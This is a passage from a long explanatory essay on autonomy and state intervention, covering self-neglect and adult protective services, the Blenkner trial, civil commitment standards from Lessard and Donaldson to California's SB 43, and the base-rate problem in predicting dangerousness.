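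Suppose an assessor finds that Miss B. cannot decide about her living conditions. On a narrow view of best interests, she should have treatment for her legs, regular meals and a clean room, and the dogs should go. Substituted judgment requires someone to work out what she would want if her mind were sound, but it isn't obvious which period of her life should guide that judgment. Ten years earlier, when she was a secretary, she might have been horrified by the house, but she might also have fought anyone who tried to take it from her.

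The English version of best interests is wider than its name suggests, because section 4 of the Act requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and the views of those who care for her. In another 2015 case, a 73-year-old man known as Mr B, who had a long-standing mental illness, refused to have an infected foot amputated. Unlike C in Broadmoor, he lacked capacity, but his wishes also prevailed. The judge visited him in hospital and refused to authorize the operation, although Mr B would soon die without it. The judge thought it wrong to take away Mr B's remaining independence for a future he did not want.

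Substituted judgment depends on knowing what the person would have wanted, even if it sounds more respectful than a best-interests standard. David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in 2006 in which relatives or other chosen surrogates predicted what treatment a patient would want in hypothetical situations. They were right 68% of the time, and did no better when the patient had picked them or had discussed the matter with them beforehand. A person who has had a profound intellectual disability since birth may have no earlier values to reconstruct. Many American laws therefore use best interests when the person's own view is unknown.

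A more radical objection is that nobody should decide in another adult's place under either standard, a view associated with the claim that everyone keeps legal capacity.

### How protective services handle self-neglect

In the United States, someone like Miss B. usually comes to official attention through adult protective services, which exist in every state and territory. According to *Adult Protective Service's Role in Addressing Older and Dependent Adult Abuse* (Liu and Delagrammatikas, 2021), these agencies investigate reports and coordinate health care, social help and legal help. All of them investigate in private homes, and in 38 states they also cover some residential facilities. Anyone can make a report, and many states require professionals such as doctors to do so.

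Most of the categories that adult protective services agencies investigate are wrongs that one person does to another, such as assault and theft. Self-neglect can occur without anyone else doing wrong, yet Reyes-Ortiz, Burnett and colleagues point out in *Medical Implications of Elder Abuse* that it is the most common report the agencies receive. In a group of older people in New Haven, Connecticut, it was the reason for 73% of protective cases over eleven years. Connecticut defined it as an older person's inability to provide herself with the services necessary to maintain good health. States can broaden such definitions. In January 2022, California extended self-neglect to people experiencing homelessness and lowered the age at which older adults qualify for protective services from 65 to 60, according to Gassoumis, Thayer and Yonashiro-Cho (2024), in *Impact of a Policy Change on Adult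 Protective Services Case Volume*.

A caseworker visits, looks at the home and tries to get the person talking. Reyes-Ortiz and colleagues regard a full geriatric examination combined with a capacity assessment as best practice. The capacity assessment matters most to what happens next, because an adult who has capacity can generally send the worker away unless she meets another legal ground, such as grave disability. Clinicians who assessed clients by video judged 38 of them impaired, and 28 of those got a guardian, while none of the other 16 clients did. The agency had presumably referred people it was already worried about, so these proportions won't hold for protective services clients in general. The assessments also led to some medical care, and the number of the 38 connected to a primary care doctor rose from 16 to 33.

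The caseworker closes the case when services are in place, when a court or another agency takes over, or when a person with capacity refuses help. A refusal leaves the person's situation unchanged. Lewis, MacNeil and colleagues (2023) write in *Effect of RISE on Repeat Elder Abuse and Self-Neglect Investigations* that protective services lack an evidence-based phase of help after the investigation. Their paper is about RISE, a program in Maine that works alongside the agency and stays with people for longer.

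The Maine Monitor describes a case that shows what longer contact can achieve. Someone had reported a woman in her seventies for self-neglect because her furnace did not work. She had no hot water and was heating the house with the oven and space heaters. Advocates spent months with her, and as she came to trust them, she told them that someone in the community was overcharging her for clearing snow and that a relative was verbally abusing her and stealing her medication. The advocates got the furnace fixed, found a new snow service and had her medicine delivered directly to her, all without having to override her wishes. A worker who had only assessed her capacity and recorded a refusal would have missed most of what was wrong.

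Stories like this are easier to find than good outcome data, which Liu, Conrad and Wilber (2020) call scarce in *Adult Protective Services' Intervention on Elder Abuse*. In San Francisco and Napa, 45 caseworkers and supervisors used a standard scale to record harm at the start and close of 2,063 cases. This is better than counting closed files. But without a comparison group, the ratings can't show whether the service caused any change in harm, and they don't cover what happened after a case closed.

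People who neglect themselves often see their situation differently than agencies do. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Elder Self Neglect Brief* (2025) summarizes interviews in which older people attributed their self-neglect to illness, a lifetime of misery, abuse and loss, and a lack of support from others. Many described daily routines that kept life normal and under their control. They felt attached to their homes, pets and faith, and resisted what they saw as threats to their identity.

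### The dignity of risk

In 1972 Robert Perske, an American chaplain who had worked with people with intellectual disabilities, published a short article on what he called the dignity of risk. He had visited Sweden and Denmark, where services let people with such disabilities travel around town, work with industrial machines and form relationships. American institutions at the time kept them away from nearly anything that could hurt them. Perske argued that ordinary people grow by taking chances, some of which go badly. He wrote that there could be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety", because taking those chances away stunts a person and implies that he is less than human.

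The argument values risk both because people learn from it and because it is a sign of equal standing, whether or not they learn anything. Perske was writing about people who could expect to become more capable. Someone with advancing dementia who leaves the gas on will not learn from the mistake, so only the reason about equal standing applies to her. That reason fits what the self-neglecting people in those interviews said about identity, but it is weaker because it has to be weighed directly against the size of the danger.

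XinQi Dong and colleagues, who followed more than 9,000 older people in Chicago, found in 2009 that those reported for self-neglect were nearly six times as likely as others to die within the next year. Illness must account for much of that difference, since it causes both self-neglect and death. Self-neglect may also make people more vulnerable to mistreatment. *Elder Self-Neglect Is Associated With Increased Risk for Elder Abuse* covered 10,333 people in Chicago, 1,460 of whom had been reported for self-neglect. Compared with the rest, those 1,460 had 1.75 times the odds of a later report of abuse and about twice the odds of a later report of neglect by a caregiver. A social services agency that already knows somebody may be more likely to notice abuse, which would inflate these figures. Even so, the Maine case shows that a person who seems to be choosing squalor may be hiding mistreatment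 by someone else.

Self-neglect can also put others at risk, such as Miss B.'s neighbors and her dogs, which couldn't choose how they lived. This is a reason to use fire codes, public health powers and animal cruelty laws, which apply to everyone whatever their mental state, but not to take over her medical decisions.

Practitioners worry most that the phrase gives tired officials an excuse for inaction, since respecting a refusal takes no effort. English reviews of deaths from self-neglect have repeatedly criticized staff who dismissed terrible conditions as a "lifestyle choice" without checking whether the person had capacity or going back to ask again. Perske's argument does not support such inaction. He wanted people to take risks as part of a fuller life, with services around them.

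Critics of protective services worry about the opposite failure. Garfield (1991), in *Elder Abuse and the States' Adult Protective Services Response*, argued that laws meant to help older people were depriving them of self-determination. Halper, in *The Double-Edged Sword*, defines paternalism to include interference by deception as well as by force, so the term covers a worker who talks her way into a house under a pretext. Regan and Springer describe how social workers in the early projects at first trusted persuasion but gradually accepted that they would sometimes have to act against a client's wishes, if only to enter the home. Regan and Springer's own model law barred both social workers and courts from deciding for a mentally competent person, "no matter how wretched the circumstances", and did not treat a refusal of services as evidence of incompetence.

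All of this assumes that stepping in at least makes people safer. In the 1960s a group of researchers in Cleveland tested that.

### The Blenkner trial

Margaret Blenkner and her colleagues at the Benjamin Rose Institute, a Cleveland charity for older people, expected to show that protective services worked. Local agencies referred 164 older people who were having trouble looking after themselves, and the researchers randomly assigned 76 to the new service and 88 to a control group. According to *The Past and Future of Home- and Community-Based Long-Term Care* (Weissert, Cready and Pawelak, 1988), the trial ran from 1964 to 1966 and admitted people who were mentally incapable of adequately caring for themselves or their interests and who lived in the community without an informal caregiver.

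For one year, experienced caseworkers gave the 76 intensive individual attention, averaging about 32 contacts per person. They were told to do whatever the situation required. They could use money, home aides, nurses, doctors, psychiatrists, lawyers and guardianship, and could place people in a protective setting. The control group still got the ordinary services of various community agencies, mostly from staff without a professional social work degree.

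*Is casework effective?*, Fischer's 1973 review of eleven controlled studies, reports the results. The researchers measured the clients' competence, the protection their surroundings gave them, their mood and their effect on others. The groups did not differ significantly on most measures. The treated group did better on physical environment and practical assistance, and the people around them were under less stress, but most of these gains were associated with a higher rate of placement in institutions. Moving a woman from a filthy house to a nursing home can improve her physical environment and relieve her relatives' stress even if she did not want to go.

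The researchers began to consider whether intensive service had sped up decline, and they kept following both groups. The share of each group that had died by the end of each year was as follows.

| Time since entering the trial | Intensive service (76 people) | Ordinary services (88 people) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 18% |
| Two years | 39% | 25% |
| Three years | 53% | 35% |
| Four years | 63% | 52% |

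Survival figures broken down by placement imply that 42 of the 76 treated people (55%) entered an institution over the four years, compared with 34 of the 88 controls (39%). Fischer reports that the treated group had significantly higher rates of institutional placement and death at the five-year follow-up.

The result for deaths is the less certain of the two. In the yearly figures, the gap in mortality is statistically significant only at three years. It narrows by the fourth year, perhaps because the service hastened some deaths among people who were already close to dying, or because the gap was partly due to chance.

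In 1976 Raymond Berger and Irving Piliavin criticized the finding, arguing that the two groups had differed from the start. Random assignment makes groups similar on average, but with fewer than a hundred people in each there can be real differences. Life tables predicted that 67% of the treated group and 70% of the controls would survive four years, but only 37% and 48% did. The treated group therefore started with slightly worse prospects, by about three percentage points, while the final gap was about eleven. Life tables don't account for how ill people already were, however, and a difference in illness could explain more of the gap.

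It is also unclear how the service could have caused deaths. The obvious explanation is the move to an institution, since a frail, confused person may do badly after leaving familiar surroundings. Among people who had entered an institution within two years, 51% of the treated group had died by then, compared with 23% of the controls. But by the fourth year the rates were nearly equal. Treated people who never entered an institution also died somewhat more often than controls who never entered one, though chance could explain the difference. These comparisons are weak because caseworkers decided whom to place and presumably chose the sickest.

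Other research gives a reason to doubt that help at home is dangerous in itself. Of fourteen comparisons of community services for older people that had reported deaths by the early 1980s, six found significantly lower mortality among those who got the service and seven found no clear difference. Only Blenkner's found significantly higher mortality. But her clients were unusual in having mental impairments and nobody to look after them, and the service could use placement and guardianship. A trial of home nurses for stroke patients is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to Miss B.

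The finding on placement is harder to dismiss, and court orders can explain very little of it. Regan and Springer report that most of the early protective programs used legal intervention for only 8 to 15% of clients, and that guardianship was often among their least used services. If Cleveland was similar, most of the people who moved into institutions did so without a court order, because a caseworker arranged it and they agreed, gave in or were too confused to object. A strict legal test of capacity protects people from that kind of pressure only if someone applies it when they agree to move as well as when they refuse.

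Blenkner advised helpers to intervene as little as possible and to introduce changes slowly, only so far as they made the client more comfortable and more acceptable to the neighbors. The findings led Regan and Springer to wonder whether protective laws mainly served a public that disliked the sight and smell of such people, or social workers who could not bear to leave them alone. They still concluded that protective services were usually beneficial "or could be", although the one randomized trial they had did not support the claim that the services were usually beneficial.

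### Nursing home placement in New Haven

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, so the best later evidence on placement is observational. *Adult protective service use and nursing home placement* (2002), by Mark Lachs and colleagues, followed 2,812 people from a long-running survey in New Haven, all at least 65 and living in the community in 1982. Over nine years, some of them were referred to protective services. Of those referred for self-neglect, 69.2% later entered a nursing home, compared with 52.3% of those referred because someone had mistreated them and 31.8% of people who had no contact with the agency.

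People who neglect themselves are often old, ill and alone, and such people enter nursing homes anyway, so the researchers adjusted for demographic, medical, functional and social factors. After adjustment, the hazard ratio was 5.23 for self-neglect and 4.02 for mistreatment, and no medical, functional or social factor in the models had a ratio close to these. At any given time, a person referred for self-neglect was about five times as likely to enter a nursing home as an otherwise similar person with no referral.

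Lachs and colleagues call protective services use an independent risk factor. That term describes a statistical association and doesn't show that the agency caused the placements. A survey can record that someone has diabetes or needs help with bathing, but it is likely to miss the stroke or the month of rapid decline that leads a neighbor to call the agency and a doctor to recommend a nursing home. It may also miss the squalor that the neighbor noticed. If so, the referral is partly a marker of a crisis, and the crisis explains part of the fivefold difference.

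It is hard to say how large that part is. An earlier analysis of the same New Haven population looked at who was referred to the agency. After adjustment for all the factors together, illness and disability at the start of the study in 1982 no longer predicted referral, but low income, nonwhite race and being over 75 did. So people were not referred simply because they had been the sickest in 1982, though their health could have worsened over the next nine years, before they were referred.

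Everyone in the Cleveland trial had come to an agency in need of protection, and the intensive service was assigned at random, so the two groups should have had broadly similar needs. The gap in placement between them was about 16 percentage points, compared with 37 in New Haven between people referred for self-neglect and people with no referral. The studies are decades apart, and Blenkner's controls also got some help, which probably narrowed the gap in Cleveland. Still, this rough comparison suggests that severity of need explains a large share of the New Haven result and that the intervention itself explains some of the rest.

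## Need for treatment or dangerousness as the ground for commitment

An adult who can refuse protective services may still be committed to a psychiatric hospital. In many American states, a court can commit someone without deciding whether he is able to make his own decisions, as happened to Frank Addington. The court must find that the person has a mental illness and that there is a further ground for commitment. For much of the twentieth century, a need for treatment was often sufficient. Since the 1970s, states have usually required that the person be dangerous, and several are now loosening that requirement.

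### The two grounds

Under a need-for-treatment test, a court may commit a person who has a mental illness, would benefit from hospital care and will not accept it voluntarily. In Wisconsin in 1971, a judge could commit anyone who was mentally ill and "a proper subject for custody and treatment". A disease counted as mental illness if the person required care for his own welfare or the welfare of others, and nobody had to predict any particular harm.

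Under a dangerousness test, the court must find that the illness makes the person likely to do serious harm to himself or someone else, usually soon. Virginia's statute, as the state's behavioral health department (DBHDS) explains it to staff, requires a "substantial likelihood" of serious physical harm "in the near future", with recent behavior as evidence. Many older statutes used only the word "dangerous", and the law professor Alexander Brooks complained that legislatures had neglected to define it.

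A Wisconsin man known as D.J.W. would probably have met the need-for-treatment test, but he did not meet the danger test. He had schizophrenia, lived with his parents and received disability benefits. A lower court ordered another year of commitment and involuntary medication, reasoning that he was a danger to himself because he could not look after himself. The state's supreme court reversed the order in 2020, ruling that depending on family and benefits did not make him dangerous (Prison Legal News, *Wisconsin Supreme Court Reverses “Dangerousness” Finding in Involuntary Commitment of Schizophrenic Man*). Conversely, a man who has just attacked his brother and whose illness responds to no known treatment would meet the danger test, but a hospital could do little for him except hold him.

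Most states also allow commitment for grave disability, meaning that a mental disorder leaves someone unable to meet basic needs such as food and shelter. *Involuntary Civil Commitments*, from the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, gives an older count of 46 states with this ground. Like the danger test, it concerns harm, but the harm comes from what the person fails to do. Who qualifies depends on which needs the statute lists, so a legislature can widen commitment considerably by adding a few words.

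### California and Wisconsin

Before 1967, Californian families could fairly easily force a relative into mental health treatment, often for long periods in state hospitals with abhorrent conditions, according to CalMatters (2023), a nonprofit news organization. The Lanterman-Petris-Short Act of 1967 was meant to end this. It let doctors hold a person for 72 hours, and then for longer periods, only if a mental disorder made that person dangerous to themselves or others, or gravely disabled. Someone who needed treatment but met none of these criteria could refuse it. A court could place a gravely disabled person under a conservatorship for a year at a time.

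In Wisconsin the change came through a lawsuit. Two police officers picked up Alberta Lessard outside her home in West Allis in October 1971 and took her to a mental health center. A county judge signed a series of orders keeping her there, and nobody told her about the proceedings that led to them. She found a lawyer herself. At a hearing almost four weeks after her arrest, the judge committed her for 30 more days and gave no reason except that she was "mentally ill".

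In *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), three federal judges thought that a person facing commitment had at least as much to lose as a criminal defendant. A committed person in Wisconsin could not vote, drive or serve on a jury. The yearly death rate in the state's mental institutions was 85.1 per 1,000, against 9.7 in the general population, and the judges did not think the patients' ages explained all of the difference. They held that the state must prove an "extreme likelihood" of immediate harm, based on a recent overt act, attempt or threat.

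The judges read this requirement into Wisconsin's existing statute. The U.S. Supreme Court had already remarked that the statute implicitly required a potential for harm "great enough to justify such a massive curtailment of liberty". According to an advocacy group's summary of *Lessard v. Schmidt*, the Supreme Court vacated the judgment twice, but the district court reinstated it in 1976.

Almost every other state adopted the Lessard standard in whole or in part, according to a critical article in National Review (2015). It quotes the legal scholar Alan Stone, who thought that the ruling, if strictly followed, would virtually end the involuntary confinement of psychiatric patients. The commitment rates that Karakus and colleagues later counted show that this did not happen.

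### Kenneth Donaldson

In 1956 Kenneth Donaldson visited his elderly parents in Florida and told them that a neighbor in Philadelphia might be poisoning his food. His father petitioned to have him committed. A county judge found that Donaldson had paranoid schizophrenia, and in January 1957 he entered the Florida State Hospital, where he stayed for nearly 15 years. The State of Minnesota's *civil commitment* materials describe a ward with one doctor, an obstetrician, for more than 1,000 men.

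According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), Donaldson had supported himself for some 14 years before his commitment, and there was no evidence that he had ever been violent or suicidal. In 1963 a halfway house offered to take him. The superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, said he would release Donaldson only to his parents, although Donaldson was 55 and O'Connor knew that his parents were too frail to take responsibility for him. A college friend asked four times between 1964 and 1968 to take him in, and O'Connor refused each time. For long periods Donaldson lived in a room with 60 patients, many of whom had come through the criminal courts. O'Connor called his treatment "milieu therapy", which hospital witnesses conceded was a euphemism for keeping him there. After O'Connor retired, the staff supported Donaldson's release, and Donaldson immediately found a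 responsible job in hotel administration.

He sued, and a jury awarded him $38,500. The appeals court upheld the award and ruled that committed patients had a constitutional right to treatment. The Supreme Court did not decide that question. It held that a state may not confine a person "without more" if he is not dangerous and can survive safely in freedom, alone or with help from willing and responsible family or friends. A diagnosis did not justify confinement, nor did a wish to give him a higher standard of living or to spare the public from seeing him. Even if his original commitment had been valid, the hospital could not keep him once the reason for it no longer existed.

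The justices did not decide whether a state may commit a harmless person for treatment, or whether dangerous patients have a right to treatment. They sent the question of O'Connor's personal liability back to the lower court. In a footnote they observed that a person is literally "dangerous to himself" if he is helpless to avoid "the hazards of freedom", even with no risk of suicide, so a gravely disabled person could count as dangerous.

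Open Oregon's *9.4 Legal Limits on Civil Commitment*, a textbook chapter, reports that people cite the decision for a broader rule, that states may commit only the dangerous. Burnstein, in *Constitutional Law—Due Process—Civil Commitment*, read it as a ban on confining harmless, capable people in a hospital that offers only custody. Burnstein's reading is closer to the text. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Burger would not rule out sheltering people who could not function in society and would suffer real harm there, but he denied that a state could justify confining someone simply by providing some treatment.

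### The arguments

The argument for committing people who need treatment goes roughly as follows:

1. Some mental illnesses stop people from recognizing that they are ill.
2. These people refuse treatment because of the illness.
3. They will probably get worse without treatment and better with it.
4. The state has a duty to protect people who cannot protect themselves.
5. It may therefore put them in a hospital before anyone gets hurt.

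The third premise was often false in the hospitals of the time. Donaldson received only custodial care, and the Lessard judges cited evidence that long involuntary stays could make symptoms worse. The first premise is true of only some patients, and Wisconsin's statute did not require anyone to check which. The argument therefore supports a narrower law than the one Wisconsin had.

The argument for requiring danger starts from what commitment takes away:

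1. Commitment can cost a person as much liberty as a prison sentence, though he may have committed no crime.
2. People with physical illnesses may refuse to go to a hospital, even when refusing is foolish.
3. Having a mental illness does not by itself make someone unable to decide about this.
4. The state therefore needs a stronger reason than the patient's likely benefit, and preventing serious harm is strong enough.
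5. A judge can check whether someone recently made a threat or attacked somebody, but whether he "needs treatment" is largely a doctor's opinion.

The last premise helps only if past acts predict future ones well, which is doubtful. Danger to oneself is also hard to reconcile with the second premise, since competent patients may refuse even life-saving treatment. The Lessard judges responded that people with mental illnesses should have the same choice as people with physical ones, unless the state can prove that the illness makes them unable to decide about hospitalization. This exception is close to a test of mental capacity, and it again makes commitment possible for the patients for whom the need-for-treatment argument is strongest.

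Families often object that a danger test makes people wait for treatment until they are desperate. For example, a man might stop taking his medication in March, lose his apartment in June and threaten a stranger in September. His mother could predict this decline in March, but under a strict danger test nobody can commit him until September, when the police may arrest him first. In 1973 the Wisconsin psychiatrist Darold Treffert described such patients as "dying with their rights on".

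Annis Pereyra of Walnut Creek, California, makes the same complaint in *This law was supposed to force more Californians into mental health treatment* (Kendall and Wiener, 2026). Police shot and killed her son in February 2026. She believes he would be alive if the county had compelled him to take an antipsychotic that had worked for him before, and she may be right, though nobody can test it.

A defender of the danger test can answer that other men also stop their medication in March and are fine in September, and that a law that allows the first man to be committed early will allow them to be committed too. Doctors and relatives can also use the months before September to offer the first man help that he might accept. This answer is weaker where there is little help to offer or he is too ill to consider it.

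Some states have tried to act earlier without returning to the old test. One ground in the Illinois statute, which the Oregon Legislature has reproduced, covers a person who refuses treatment, cannot understand his need for it because of his illness, and is likely to deteriorate until he becomes dangerous or unable to meet his basic needs. One of Wisconsin's five ways of showing danger is similar. These laws address the families' complaint better than a pure danger test does, and they require a judge to consider whether the patient can choose. But they also require a longer-range forecast, which is harder to get right.

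### The recent widening

California's Senate Bill 43, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2023, keeps the structure of the 1967 Act but changes the definition of "gravely disabled". San Diego County's *Senate Bill 43* sets out the new one.

| | Before SB 43 | Added by SB 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Mental health disorder or chronic alcoholism | Severe substance use disorder, alone or with a mental health disorder |
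| What the person cannot provide for | Food, clothing or shelter | Personal safety or necessary medical care |

A Sonoma County official told KRCB, a local broadcaster, that the law would now cover people who wander in traffic. The bill defines "personal safety" as the ability to survive safely in the community without involuntary detention or treatment, which is close to the Supreme Court's wording in Donaldson's case. "Necessary medical care" means care for physical conditions, so refusing psychiatric drugs is not enough by itself.

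The California Legislature's analysis of the bill records the view that procedures meant to protect people from the state had become an obstacle to treating them. Opponents replied that widening the definition would not add beds. In KQED's *A war of compassion*, Michelle Doty Cabrera, who heads the association of county behavioral health directors, said that expanding conservatorships would not solve the lack of housing and treatment funding.

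President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets*, pushes other states in the same direction. It cannot change the criteria in state law, but it directs the Attorney General to seek the reversal of court precedents that impede commitment. It also directs federal agencies to help states adopt "maximally flexible" standards and, in some grant programs, to favor places that commit people who live on the streets and cannot care for themselves. New York had already widened its commitment standard that spring to expressly cover people at substantial risk of physical harm because a mental illness leaves them unable or unwilling to meet essential needs, including medical care. Supporters of a 2026 Kentucky law said it would give courts more tools to help people with mental illness (Buczek, 2026, *New Kentucky law expands mental health treatment options*).

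California has moved more cautiously since SB 43. In 2026 legislators considered linking conservatorship to CARE Court, a civil court program that arranges treatment plans for people with severe psychotic illnesses. Jennifer Farrell told LAist that her brother, who has schizophrenia and uses methamphetamine, had stayed housed through the program for a few months and then disappeared back onto the streets. Opponents called the proposal expensive and coercive. In September Governor Newsom signed two laws that made only small changes to the program, according to LAist's *New laws make incremental tweaks to California's mental health court* (2026).

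### What SB 43 has done so far

Focal News' *California's Expanded Conservatorship Law Yields Modest Gains, Data Shows* (2026) reports little sign that SB 43 has had the effects people expected, whether families who hoped it would get their relatives into treatment or disability rights groups who thought it would traumatize large numbers of people. Kendall and Wiener asked California's 25 most populous counties how many people were under a one-year mental health conservatorship just before the law took effect there, and how many were at the time of the survey. Across the 19 counties that gave usable figures, the total had risen by 4%. In 12 of them, the number had grown by less than 5% or had fallen. Three counties had used the law to conserve people for a substance use disorder alone, for a total of six people.

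Short detentions rose more. In San Mateo County, 72-hour holds increased by over a quarter in the six months after the law took effect. Los Angeles County recorded more than 500 holds for severe substance use disorder in the first half of 2026. So police and clinicians were using the new definition, but few of the people they detained under it seem to have been placed under conservatorship.

County officials attribute this partly to how the law works. The legislature added addiction to a process that usually starts with a 72-hour hold and was designed for illnesses that last longer than that. A person who can't look after himself because of drugs often recovers that ability as they wear off. By the time anyone could petition for a conservatorship, he no longer meets the definition, although he may meet it again a week later.

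Some counties had also improved their voluntary services at about the same time, so more people accepted care without an order. Officials may also be reluctant to use the law. Cabrera told reporters that there was little evidence for forced addiction treatment, and cited research suggesting that it can lower tolerance for drugs and so raise the risk of an overdose after release.

The evidence is also early. Only two of the 58 counties applied the law immediately, according to the ABA Journal, and many, including Los Angeles, waited until the January 2026 deadline. Comparing caseloads before and after the law cannot show what would have happened without it. Most counties don't record whether they conserved someone under the new safety or medical care criteria, so the 4% could include people who would have qualified without them. Still, the figures are evidence against the prediction of a large,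 immediate increase in conservatorships.

### Detention and forced treatment

The power to hold a patient does not necessarily include the power to medicate him, but British Columbia's law combined the two. A doctor there can admit a patient involuntarily if the patient has a mental disorder, needs treatment in a designated facility, cannot be admitted voluntarily, and needs care to prevent deterioration or to protect himself or others. These criteria are broader than a danger test. Once the patient was admitted, the law treated him as consenting to any psychiatric treatment the facility's director authorized, even if he was capable of deciding for himself. Nor could he choose a representative to decide for him.

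In July 2026 Justice Lauren Blake of the province's Supreme Court ruled this "deemed consent" unconstitutional (Mach, 2026, *BC Supreme Court*). The Council of Canadians with Disabilities, which brought the case, had not challenged the power to detain, which still stands. Blake found that the rules denied these patients a choice that every other capable patient in the province has, and perpetuated the stereotype that people with mental disorders lack capacity. She suspended the ruling for six months so that the legislature could write new rules.

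The legislature will have to decide what happens when a patient who is capable of deciding about treatment refuses it. If he is in the hospital only because he needs treatment, his refusal removes most of the reason for keeping him. If he is there because he is dangerous, the hospital still has a reason to hold him, but it may be holding him without treating him. New York has separated the power to confine from the power to medicate since 1986, when its highest court held in *Rivers v. Katz* that, outside emergencies, a hospital may not medicate an objecting patient unless a judge finds that he lacks the capacity to decide about the treatment.

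## Predicting danger and the problem of false positives

A danger test requires a prediction, and judges usually rely on a psychiatrist or psychologist to make it. Researchers have also built checklists and computer models to make these predictions. Most of these methods do better than chance. But because serious violence and suicide are rare, even an accurate method will mostly flag people who would never have done either.

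### Base rates and Bayes' rule

The *sensitivity* of a test is the share of dangerous people it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless people it clears. Researchers can calculate either number only once they know who turned out to be dangerous. A judge knows only that the test has flagged someone, so she needs the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged people who would do harm.

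That share depends on the base rate as well as on the test. Call the base rate p, the sensitivity s and the specificity c. Of everyone tested, a fraction s × p are dangerous and flagged, and a fraction (1 − c) × (1 − p) are harmless and flagged anyway. Dividing the dangerous people who are flagged by everyone who is flagged gives Bayes' rule:

positive predictive value = (s × p) / [(s × p) + (1 − c) × (1 − p)]

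Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl applied this reasoning to psychiatric detention in *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment* (1968). They supposed that one person in 1,000 will kill, and that a test correctly identifies 95% of those who will kill and 95% of those who won't. Testing 100,000 people would give the following results.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will kill | 95 | 5 | 100 |
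| Will not kill | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged people are killers, or 1.9%. Criminal lawyers like to say that it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to suffer. Livermore and colleagues asked how anyone could then prefer locking up 54 harmless people to leaving one dangerous man free. (The exact ratio in their example is closer to 53.)

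The phrase "false positive rate" causes confusion because writers on violence have used it in two senses. It can mean the share of harmless people whom the test flags, which is 5% in this example, or the share of flagged people who are harmless, which is 98%.

The same calculation is easier in odds. Dividing the sensitivity by one minus the specificity gives the *positive likelihood ratio*, which is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 for this test. A flag multiplies the odds of danger by 19, so odds of 1 to 999 become 19 to 999, or about 1 to 53. The result changes a great deal when danger is more common in the group tested. Livermore and colleagues found that in a group five times as likely to kill as the general population, the test would flag about ten harmless people for each killer. If one person in ten were dangerous, about two-thirds of the people flagged would be dangerous.

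Relatives and police officers bring in people who have already frightened them, so the base rate of dangerousness in a commitment court must be higher than it would be if the court screened 100,000 members of the public. The *Lessard* judges' demand for a recent act, attempt or threat would raise it further. How far it rises is hard to establish, because a hospital that detains dangerous people doesn't normally find out what they would have done outside.

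### Baxstrom and Dixon

Johnnie Baxstrom was serving a short sentence for assault when New York moved him to Dannemora, a hospital that the prison department ran for mentally ill convicts. His sentence expired in December 1961, but the state kept him there because its psychiatrists thought him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In February 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York had denied him equal protection of the law, partly because he had not had the jury trial that other people facing commitment could demand. The state then had to move 967 patients from Dannemora and a similar hospital, Matteawan, to 18 civil hospitals, where the staff were very afraid of them.

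Henry Steadman, a sociologist at the state's mental health department, and his colleague Joseph Cocozza studied what happened next. Steadman's *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* reports that the patients caused much less trouble than most people had expected. Over more than four years, only 26 of the 967 went back to a hospital for the criminally insane. At the end of that period, about half were still in civil hospitals and 14% had died. Steadman's figure for those in the community is a third, while *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) gives 27%.

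The researchers read the full files of 246 patients. A fifth had some record of assault after the transfer, in hospital or outside. Hospitals released 121 of the 246, and police arrested 21 of these over an average of about two and a half years. Courts convicted nine, mostly of misdemeanors.

The state's psychiatrists may still have had some ability to tell which patients were dangerous. In the two years before the ruling, they had approved the transfer of 359 other patients, and only 6% of that group had a recorded assault, compared with 20% of the Baxstrom patients. But the approved patients were also more than ten years older on average, which may explain the difference. The Baxstrom patients were also not typical of people whom courts commit today. The men were 48 on average when they moved, and the patients had spent an average of 14 years in hospitals for the criminally insane. Some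 had presumably once been dangerous but had grown out of it while confined.

The researchers checked 98 of the released patients for actual violence against another person, whether it had led to an arrest or only to a return to hospital, and found it in 14 cases. Youth and a serious criminal record were the best predictors. Of the 36 patients who were under 50 and had a relatively serious record, 11 were violent, compared with three of the other 62. A rule of detaining everyone who met both criteria would therefore have held 11 of the 14 violent patients, along with 25 who were not violent. The rule would have been wrong 28 times, whereas predicting that nobody would be violent would have been wrong 14 times. The rule would probably do worse on new patients, since the researchers had chosen it to fit these ones.

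The 26 who went back to the secure hospitals tended to be younger and to have worse records, but *Follow-Up on Baxstrom Patients Returned to Hospitals for the Criminally Insane* (1973) found no factor that significantly set them apart.

A federal court forced a similar release in Pennsylvania in 1971, in a case brought by Donald Dixon and other patients at Farview State Hospital. The state had to move 586 men it had been holding as mentally ill and dangerous. Terence Thornberry and Joseph Jacoby followed the 438 who reached the community, and reported in 1979 that 14% had injured or tried to injure someone within four years. That is almost exactly the proportion among Baxstrom's 98. Both figures are probably too low, because they come from official records, which miss much violence. But even if the true figures were twice as high, most of these people would not have been violent.

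New York had held Baxstrom for years as a danger to other people, but the harm that followed his release was to himself. He won his release from a civil hospital in May 1966, when a jury decided that he was not mentally ill, and died within weeks during epileptic seizures. Rappeport, in *A Response to "Implications from the Baxstrom Experience"*, notes evidence that he had stopped taking his medication.

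### Clinical judgment and statistics

A clinical prediction is a professional's opinion, based on an interview, a file or both. An actuarial prediction comes from a formula that gives fixed weights to facts such as age and past arrests. Paul Meehl, one of the three who devised the screening example, had spent years showing that a doctor who understands a patient does not necessarily predict better than a formula, contrary to a common assumption. He and his coauthors knew of about sixty studies that compared the two methods, and only one clearly favored the clinicians.

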